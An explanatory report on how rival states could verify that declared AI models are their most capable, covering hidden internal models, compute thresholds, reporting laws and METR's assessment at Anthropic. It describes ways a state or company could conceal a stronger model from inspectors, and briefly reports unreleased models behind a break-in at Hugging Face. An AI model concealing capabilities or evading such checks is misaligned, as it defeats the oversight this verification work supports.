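# Showing that the AI models a state declares are its most capable systems

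## What a capability declaration is and why a true one can still mislead

A capability declaration is a statement in which one state tells another which AI systems it has and how they score on agreed tests. The declaring state makes the statement, and its rival, the checking state, has to judge it. Each side hopes to learn how strong the other's best AI is, much as arms control treaties have given rivals figures for each other's missiles and warheads. No two states publicly exchange such declarations, so anyone designing one has to work from research on verification, the current behavior of AI developers and governments, and the record of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons declarations.

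A declaration may contain false figures or leave something out, and omissions are much harder to catch. The most serious omission would be a model stronger than any on the list, such as a classified military system, a model that a company uses only internally, or one that the government does not know about.

### Making and scoring a frontier model

The systems at issue are frontier models. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines them as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, plus the software that runs them.

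Developers train a model in stages. In first-stage training, they start with random parameters and have the model predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data, adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Any later training is called post-training. It includes training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces behaviour that scores well. Post-training often takes far less computing than the first stage, yet it can greatly improve a model at a particular kind of work, such as programming. A developer can also make several quite different products by post-training separate copies of the same first-stage model. Running a finished model, to answer a question or carry out a task, is called inference.

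Training an AI model uses compute, the computing work that AI chips do. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for first-stage training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation of 40% (the share of that peak it achieves in practice) performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the training takes roughly 4.2 million chip-hours, or 17 days on ten thousand chips.

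A capability score is the share of tasks a model completes on a fixed test in one area, such as finding security flaws in software. The score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, because the same model may do better with more time, better tools or more attempts. If a model solves a certain task on 30% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five (1 − 0.7⁵). Two states that want to compare scores must first agree on the test conditions.

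### Three true entries and a missing fourth

Suppose a state has four models and declares three of them. The scores here are invented percentages on two agreed tests.

| Model | Declared? | Cyberattack test | Biology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 52 | 61 |
| B | Yes | 74 | 58 |
| C | Yes | 66 | 70 |
| D | No | 88 | 49 |

Every entry on the state's list is true, and a checking state that re-ran both tests on A, B and C would get the same numbers. But it would wrongly conclude that its rival's best cyberattack score is 74, when D scores 88. The 74 is the declared best, meaning the highest score in that area among the models on the list, and D is an undeclared stronger model. D is stronger only at cyberattack and scores lowest of the four on the biology test, so an analyst looking for a rival's most capable all-round system could easily overlook it.

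A capability declaration is correct if the models it lists exist and score as stated, but it can still mislead if it is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something that should be on the list. Nuclear safeguards inspectors worked out this distinction between correctness and completeness, and it applies to AI because the two properties require different evidence. The checking state already has the list, so it can check correctness by asking to test any model on it. It can't check completeness this way, because completeness depends on everything in the country that is not on the list, and nobody can hand all of that over for testing.

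Testing the listed models more thoroughly does little to show that the list is complete. A government hiding D would expect re-tests, so it would have every reason to report A, B and C accurately. Clean results are therefore about as likely with a hidden model as without one. A false entry would be informative, since a government that lies about one model may well lie about others. But even confirming every entry cannot prove that the list is complete, though finding D would disprove it. The checking state should become more confident if a search that would probably have found D, had it existed, finds nothing. How much more confident depends on the search's detection probability, which is the chance that it exposes a violation if there is one.

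### What the checking state wants to know

The checking state mostly cares about the strongest system its rival could use. It will want to know this for each area of capability, because hacking and pathogen design call for different defences. In the example, it might harden its power grid against attackers of B's ability and then face D. If the two states had also agreed to keep models below some level of capability, D might exceed that limit, which is what the declaration was meant to rule out. If the hidden model were good at AI research, it could help build its own successor, so the gap between the declared best model and the real one might widen over time.

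Plenty of omissions would do no such harm. An old chatbot that scores 40 on both tests leaves the declared best where it was.

When two rivals are close in capability, a single undeclared model could change which of them is ahead. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China is seen as slightly behind the United States at the cutting edge.

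An incomplete declaration could even leave the checking state worse off than none at all. Without a declaration, its analysts would keep a wide range of guesses about the rival's best system and plan with the upper end in mind, but a declaration might lead them to settle on 74 and stop worrying about 88. If D came to light later, the checking state would have reason to doubt every earlier declaration, including the honest parts, and it might not be able to tell whether its rival had lied or had not known about D. The UN Scientific Advisory Board hopes that verification could provide a common, trusted source of information about AI capacities and so lower the risk of an arms race, but discovering D would probably raise that risk.

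### Why a model is easier to hide than a missile

Satellites can photograph the factory that makes a ballistic missile and the launcher it needs, and building a second missile takes about as much work as building the first. An AI model, however, is a file that can be copied with almost no work. At two bytes per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive that a satellite could not see. An undeclared model would run on the same kind of chips in the same kind of building as a declared one, so a photograph of the roof would not show which of the two was inside.

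Even with the model's file, an inspector would need to run the model to find out how capable it is. Some techniques infer a model's abilities from its inner workings, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges them inadequate for reliable verification by another party.

A state may also sign an incomplete declaration in good faith, because companies build most frontier models, including some they have not released. A government generally knows which missiles it has ordered, but it has to find out which AI models exist in its jurisdiction before it can declare them.

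Training a hidden model still uses compute, which leaves a physical trace. The Board considers compute one of the most promising things to verify because frontier training needs a great deal of it and because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that one can count and control. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and strategy, treats training compute as moderately transparent because data centres and their power sources are visible, and notes that an agreement could compel known sites to produce logs of their use. Those logs would not cover sites that nobody has identified. Compute is also only indirect evidence of capability. Finding 10²⁵ operations that no declared use explains would suggest that another model might exist, but would not show what it could do.

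The Board's list of what states could verify reflects this. It includes the total number of AI chips in use, their location, and whether systems follow declared protocols. The chip count comes closest to testing whether a declaration is complete, because it is a total, but nothing on the list directly establishes that there are no undeclared models.

Some researchers would limit compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of AI training. A state verifying the agreement would check whether anyone had trained too large a model. That check would not show how capable a rival's best model is, because post-training can add a lot of ability for comparatively little compute.

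States have before limited an agreement to what they could easily see. According to War on the Rocks, negotiations for a comprehensive nuclear test ban failed, and the treaty that followed in 1963 left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive verification. A capability declaration that covered only publicly released models would likewise be limited to what other states can easily see.

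### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China, which have the most powerful models, have started to talk about AI, but their agreements fall well short of declaring capabilities. In November 2024 they reached an agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control, and *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it through an official dialogue about military AI. According to Lim and Kok, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a broader AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it then.

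On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November (both statements are in ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

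EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel, which incidents were reportable or what either side should do after an alert.

Even a well-run incident channel would do a different job from a declaration, which is an inventory that exists whether or not anything has gone wrong. A state could report every incident for years without revealing a secret model that never caused one. If a secret model did cause an incident, the state would have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it might expose the model.

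The November exchanges added little on this point. Bessent said beforehand that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the official Chinese account (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The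 pledge concerns how armed forces use AI, so a state could keep it without disclosing anything about which systems it has.

These accounts cover the leaders' meeting, not a separate session of the AI dialogue. None mentions a requirement to list models or report scores, and neither the dialogue nor the incident channel is known to include one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

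Sharing test methods could still be useful groundwork. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, one of the most valuable things US-China engagement on AI could produce is an exchange of approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering novel pathogens or evading human control. Rivals who tested for the same things in the same way could at least interpret each other's scores, though they still would not know which models' scores were missing.

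*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check. It covers verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. A bare assurance that a list of models is complete would not yet be such a claim, because it doesn't specify which systems count or on what date.

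## Wording the claim so that it can be checked

The claim "these are our most capable systems" doesn't specify whether an unfinished model counts, or how much better an undeclared system would have to be to make the claim false. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about a country's AI and still disagree about whether the claim was true. A government found to have an undeclared model could choose whichever interpretation made its claim true.

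A more exact version is that no system under jurisdiction J, on date T, would exceed the declared best in area D by more than margin M under the agreed test conditions. In symbols, let S be the set of all systems under jurisdiction J on date T, let s(x, D) be the score that system x would get in area D under those conditions, and let b(D) be the declared best in that area. The claim is then:

s(x, D) ≤ b(D) + M, for every system x in S and every agreed area D.

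A single unlisted system can make this claim false, but the state can leave weak models off the list without affecting it. The word "would" extends the claim to untested systems, so the state can't make it true by leaving its best model untested. The wording also gives the state a reason to test its listed models properly, because half-hearted testing lowers b(D) and makes it easier for an unlisted system to make the claim false.

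### What counts as one system

The narrowest unit is a model's weights, the trained parameters in its file. Weights are easy to identify because an inspector can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file and later use it to confirm that the tested model is the listed one. But weights have no score until someone runs them under particular test conditions.

The widest unit the claim could cover is the weights plus the tools, the running budget and any number of copies working together as agents, which is closer to what a rival would face. If an army wrote software that raised a declared model's cyberattack score from 74 to 88, the list of weights would still be complete, but the checking state would be as badly misled as if there were a hidden model.

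If the claim doesn't limit how much compute a model may use when it runs, hardly any state could keep it true. Extra attempts can raise a model's score, so a state could beat its own declared best just by running a listed model for longer.

Companies already run into this problem when they compare models. In December 2026 the US developer Anthropic published scores for its own and OpenAI's models on a general capability index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. But Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one, so the three-point gap may partly reflect the different set-ups.

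A reasonable compromise is to list weights but score each model as a system, with the same tools, chip-hours per task and number of copies for every model. The state could add the highest score it has obtained from each listed model under any conditions. The rival would learn more from that score, but it would be harder to check because the state may want to keep its best tools secret.

### Which versions of a model count

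Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and an unfinished checkpoint may already beat every model on the list. Two existing laws can apply before training is finished. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, covers a developer once it has started training a large enough model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing a compute threshold, or of learning that it will, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The law firm Orrick points out in *EU Commission* (2025) that this notice may be due before training is complete.

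Checkpoints make a capability claim harder to check, because a model fresh from first-stage training may do badly on the agreed test yet be a few weeks of post-training away from beating the declared best. First-stage models are commonly measured by pretraining loss, which reflects how well they predict text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. According to 机器之心, three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index. Checkpoints with similar pretraining losses could therefore end up about ten points apart.

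It seems better to count each checkpoint as it stands on date T and to list large training runs in progress separately, with their start dates and planned compute. A claim about what a checkpoint might become would be a forecast, which nobody could check on that date.

Fine-tuned copies, which are models given further training on specialised data, pose the opposite problem because there are so many of them. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. That rule may be sensible for assigning legal duties, but a declaration based on it would leave out a copy that an army had tuned for cyberattacks with 1% of the original compute. SB 53 instead adds the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training. Every tuned copy of a model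 above the threshold therefore also exceeds it, and a list of them all could run to thousands of entries. The state could keep the list short by declaring families, each containing every model that descends from one first-stage run, along with the highest score any member reaches in each area.

The family should include copies without refusal training, the post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A public chatbot's score on a cyberattack or biology test depends on how often it refuses as well as on what it can do. If a model could solve 70% of the tasks but refuses 40% of them, spread evenly across those it can and can't solve, it will score 42%. The developer or the government may hold a copy that refuses nothing and would score 70%, which is the figure the checking state needs.

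### A leader for each area

Suppose the two states agreed to compare only all-round ability. In the earlier example of four models, the hidden model averages 68.5 across the two tests and the best declared model averages 68. That half-point lead would fall within any sensible margin, even though the hidden model beats the declared best at cyberattack by 14 points.

Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory page, the method puts many tests on a common scale of difficulty and gives each model one score, even if the model has taken only some of the tests. That score is useful for following progress over time, but it can't show that one model leads in hacking and another in pathogen design, so the declaration needs to name the leading model in each area.

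Such splits are to be expected. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. This account comes from *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A developer that concentrates its post-training on one area can lead there without leading elsewhere.

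The claim should also cover narrow systems. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences might be a country's best at some biological design task and fall outside that definition.

Some areas are hard to score. The checking state would want to know how good its rival's models are at AI research, but part of that work is judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Two states could use human graders, but they would have to agree on who the graders are. For AI research, they may only be able to agree on a claim limited to tasks with checkable answers, which would leave out part of what matters.

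### How large a margin

The claim needs a margin because scores are noisy. On a test of 200 tasks, the score of a model that succeeds 74% of the time has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. If two such models are tested on separate random samples of 200 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.4 points. With a margin of 5 points, an unlisted model exactly as good as the best declared model would appear to break the claim in about 13% of such comparisons. With 1,000 tasks per sample, this would happen in about 0.5% of comparisons.

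Too wide a margin makes the claim true but useless. With a margin of 15, the claim would hold despite the hidden model in the earlier example, since 88 is below 74 + 15. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model, from November 2026, scored 186.3, 6.9 points above its best released model. With a margin of 7, a list of only the released models would satisfy the claim, though that margin is larger than the 4.7-point step from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

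The test must also be hard enough that a system could beat the declared best score by more than the margin. If the declared best is 96 out of 100 and the margin is 5, no system can disprove the claim. Existing tests have had trouble with this. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the model. If the margin covered the upper end of that interval, another system could have a time horizon more than five times as long without disproving the claim.

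METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The two states would need to agree in advance when to replace a test, perhaps once any declared score passes 80.

### Whose systems, and on what date

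The simplest reading of jurisdiction is territory, but it is probably also the easiest to get around. A company could train its best model in a rented data centre abroad or leave it with a foreign subsidiary. Its home government could then truthfully say that no such model existed in its territory.

A test of control closes most of this gap. SB 53 defines an affiliate of a company as anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The law uses this definition only to add up revenue, but two states could borrow the wording. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to rented computing, treating chips in many places as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

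Foreign open-weight models, which anyone can download, are awkward under either test. If an army runs one unmodified, the rival can download the same file, so little is hidden. If the army fine-tunes it, the result may be the strongest cyberattack system in the country even though no domestic company trained it. The claim should therefore cover any system the state or its companies can run for themselves, wherever it came from. The same model may then appear on both states' lists, which does no harm. But "can run" also covers weights stolen from the rival, which no government is likely to list. The two sides could exclude stolen copies from the wording, which would leave a known gap, or include them and expect that clause to fail when it matters most.

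A claim about a single date is easier for a state to sign than a lasting promise, but it can soon be out of date. Anthropic's best internal score rose from 181.8 in September 2026 to 186.3 in November, so a claim with a margin of 4 could have become false in about two months. Fixing the date well in advance also gives a state a reason to delay finishing its best model until the day after. The checking state could instead choose the date afterwards, from the previous three months, and the declaring state could promise to report any new most capable model within two weeks, the period the EU uses.

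With these choices made, the claim might read:

> On the date chosen, no AI system that our government, companies or residents control or can run for themselves would score more than 5 points above our highest declared score on the agreed cyberattack test or the agreed biology test. This claim covers all such systems, wherever their chips are, including unfinished, fine-tuned and unrestricted versions. It assumes that each system is tested with the agreed tools and no more than 10 chip-hours per task.

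### Three ways to draw up the list

The claim sets out what must be true of the list, but officials still need a rule for deciding which models go on it.

The first option is to list every model above a training-compute threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk". SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP. Baker and colleagues include public disclosure of all frontier models among the rules that states might one day verify, and use "frontier" to mean models trained on thousands of high-end chips for several months. Five thousand of the chips described earlier, running for three months at 40% utilisation, would do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, between the two legal thresholds.

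A threshold is practical because developers can tell before training whether they will cross it, and because large training runs leave evidence in their use of chips and electricity. California must review its definition every year from 2027 and consider whether outsiders could verify who it covers.

The weakness is that some very capable models fall below the line. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded 10²⁶, and expected other major developers to cross it soon. Yet in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. The compute total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the largest Claude models could still be above the line, since the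 disclosure covers only "most" of them. Even so, a list of models above 10²⁶ could omit some that are near the top in capability.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, adds to the problem because it can produce powerful abilities with a fraction of the compute (Cravath, a law firm, 2026). Training compute is a poor guide to capability in general, so changing the compute threshold helps only up to a point. Anthropic wants US law to set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a draft bill with that threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. His objection is weaker for a declaration, where exceeding the threshold might only mean adding a row to a table.

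The AI Act has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it matches the most advanced ones, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold does not. But the Commission can only designate models it has heard of, and a rival state likewise could not designate a model it did not suspect existed.

The second option is to list each developer's best model in each area. Baker and colleagues treat "the model outperforms the developer's other models" as something a verifier could check. If every developer is covered and ranks its own models correctly, the list must contain the country's best system in each area, because that system is also its developer's best. This option needs no compute threshold and keeps the list short.

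This option works only if the list of developers is complete. Legislators tend to leave out small developers. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would also vary its requirements by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A size limit would be a mistake here, because a small firm that distils a strong model could lead in one area.

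The third option is for an official to sign a statement that no stronger system exists, which is exactly the claim the checking state cares about. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, similarly recommend that companies disclosing how they use their chips state explicitly that they are not using certain loopholes, such as external compute, and publish this where misreporting brings penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards would then do a good deal of checking themselves to make sure they weren't lying.

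People can only vouch for what they know, and Dean and Larsen warn of conspiracies inside a company that its leaders don't know about. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. If a capability declaration had the same exemption, a government that didn't know about a hidden model could sign it without breaking any rule. It would be better to keep the claim absolute, so that a hidden model makes it false whatever the signer knew, and to let good faith affect only the penalty. The signer should also attach a record of who was asked and what they were asked, because a bare statement that no more capable model exists gives the checking state almost nothing to examine.

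### Four companies and a defence ministry

The three rules can give very different results for the same country. The systems and scores below are invented, and the margin is 5 points.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Cyberattack | Biology | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? | Developer's best in some area? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company W, released model | 2 × 10²⁶ | 74 | 66 | Yes | Yes | No |
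| Company W, internal model | 9 × 10²⁵ | 80 | 72 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company X, trained abroad | 6 × 10²⁵ | 70 | 78 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company Y, distilled model | 4 × 10²⁴ | 77 | 40 | No | No | Yes |
| Company Z, older large model | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 55 | 58 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defence ministry, fine-tuned foreign open-weight model | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 88 | 35 | No | No | Only if the ministry counts as a developer |

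A 10²⁶ threshold produces a list of two models, one of which is Company Z's weak system. The highest declared scores are 74 for cyberattack and 66 for biology. An official who signed the negative statement based on this list would be wrong in both areas. W's internal model and the ministry's system exceed the cyberattack limit of 79, and W's internal model and X's model exceed the biology limit of 71.

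Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ adds W's internal model and X's model. The declared best biology score is now correct, at 78, provided that jurisdiction means control. If it meant territory, X's model would be excluded and the declared best would be 72, which X's 78 exceeds by slightly more than the margin. Company Y's model is still missing, but this doesn't make the claim false because its score of 77 is below the new cyberattack best of 80. The ministry's system is also missing, and its score of 88 still makes the claim false. The ministry used only 10²³ FLOP for fine-tuning, about 1% of the compute used in the original training, so no plausible threshold for modified models would have included its system.

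If only companies count as developers, listing each developer's best system gives the same declared scores, 80 and 78. If the ministry also counts, the cyberattack score becomes 88 and the negative statement is true in both areas. The official could not have found the ministry's system in any company's records, and so would have to ask the ministry.

For a real declaration, the second rule seems the best way to build the list, provided government bodies count as developers, and the signed statement should accompany the list. A compute threshold would still be useful as a cross-check. If chip records showed a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations that matched no listed family, the checking state could ask what the run had produced, and the declaring state would have to show that the result scored below the best declared model.

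## Getting a full list from private developers

A government compiling such a list has to get most of the names from companies. Their product pages won't be enough, because a company's best model is often unreleased.

### How far ahead the unreleased models are

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates (Mills, *AI employees sound alarm*, Axios, 2026). Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. People in and around the two companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, a list of released models would fall further behind their most capable systems with each generation.

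Public results support the anonymous sources' claims, although such sources may exaggerate. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of other mathematical problems. Mills also reports that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so a model can affect outsiders before they know it exists.

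In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model already scored higher on the company's own index than any model it had released by early December. A declaration limited to Anthropic's released models would therefore have been at least two months out of date.

Including internal models can also change estimates of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and otherwise progressed at its old speed. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. IFP, a US think tank, warns that automating AI research could widen the gap between internal and public models.

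Outsiders know some of this only because companies chose to publish it. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's, and said that labs rarely share this kind of data.

### What developers already have to report

Existing rules deal mainly with accidents, misuse and public products, so many of the duties begin when a company releases a model.

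| Rule or agreement | What triggers it | Does it cover a model never released? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Release, for public reports; risk assessments of internal use, for confidential summaries | Partly |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | It registers the developer, not each model |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Crossing a compute threshold; putting a model on the EU market | Doubtful, unless the company plans to sell it there |
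| US and UK testing agreements | The developer offers access | Only if the developer volunteers it |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The developer offers access, up to 30 days before release | Only if the developer volunteers it |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Offering a service to the public | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) comes closest to what a declaration needs. It requires a company to publish a report on a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for evaluation. The company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use.

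Under a separate clause, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office already runs a confidential online portal for these summaries, which it describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

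These summaries would still make a poor inventory, because the law requires a summary of each risk assessment but doesn't require a list of the company's models or their scores. It also doesn't cover models below its compute threshold, such as Company W's internal model in the earlier example.

The summaries may also never reach the national government, which would sign a declaration. SB 53 expressly lets California officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

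New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The two laws require identical transparency reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), but New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure of their business names, addresses, main owners and contacts (PolicyRisk, *New York S 8828*). The state will publish the names of those that file. A company with only internal models would have to register if it developed them in New York, so the register could help a government decide which companies to ask. The state's Department of Financial Services can also make further rules, and might use that power to ask about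 models.

The EU's rules send disclosures directly to regulators, while California makes companies publish them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The Commission may get early notice of a large model that a company plans to sell in Europe. But the AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, and under the code of practice, companies submit their main safety report around the time of release. It is therefore unclear whether the EU's rules would bring to light a model that a company uses heavily but never sells.

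In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluate advanced models. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to block a release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by arrangement with developers. The June 2026 order sets up a classified benchmark of cyberattack ability and encourages developers to provide access before release. Because that access is timed to a release, the order sets no time for access to a model that a company never intends to release.

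Outsiders can't tell whether the US government's unpublished rules go further than its public ones. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the framework that officials use to screen frontier models, and the government handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026)). The government may know more about internal models than the public rules suggest, but a rival can't rely on knowledge that the government keeps secret.

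China's 2023 measures require some providers of public AI services to file with the internet regulator and undergo a security assessment. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Asia Society finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Chinese officials might therefore struggle to rank the country's models even if every company reported them.

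Neither government could get a complete list from these public rules alone. Each would also have to require developers to report their best models, including those they don't plan to release.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a useful test of how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The data included scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

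METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. The estimate was 1.9 times using Anthropic's index alone and 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. A rival watching only the growth of Anthropic's data centres would therefore probably have missed the speed-up.

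The public saw much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say which findings depended on them. That may be enough for a reader who trusts METR, but a rival government would have little reason to accept the conclusions without seeing the evidence.

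Private access exposed one misleading impression in Anthropic's public risk report in August, which stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone judging a declaration should likewise see a company's working records, because a carefully worded summary can be accurate and still mislead.

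The assessment provides much less evidence about whether Anthropic had a model that METR didn't hear about. METR was measuring the speed of research, which doesn't require a search for missing models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. That check might have required a fuller account of where the compute went. There is no evidence that Anthropic dropped it to hide a model, but a company that was hiding one could drop a check in the same way.

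Voluntary access also puts some pressure on the evaluator. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A government relying on evaluators should give them a legal right of access, so that a company can't end an inspection because it dislikes the questions.

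### Evaluators who stay

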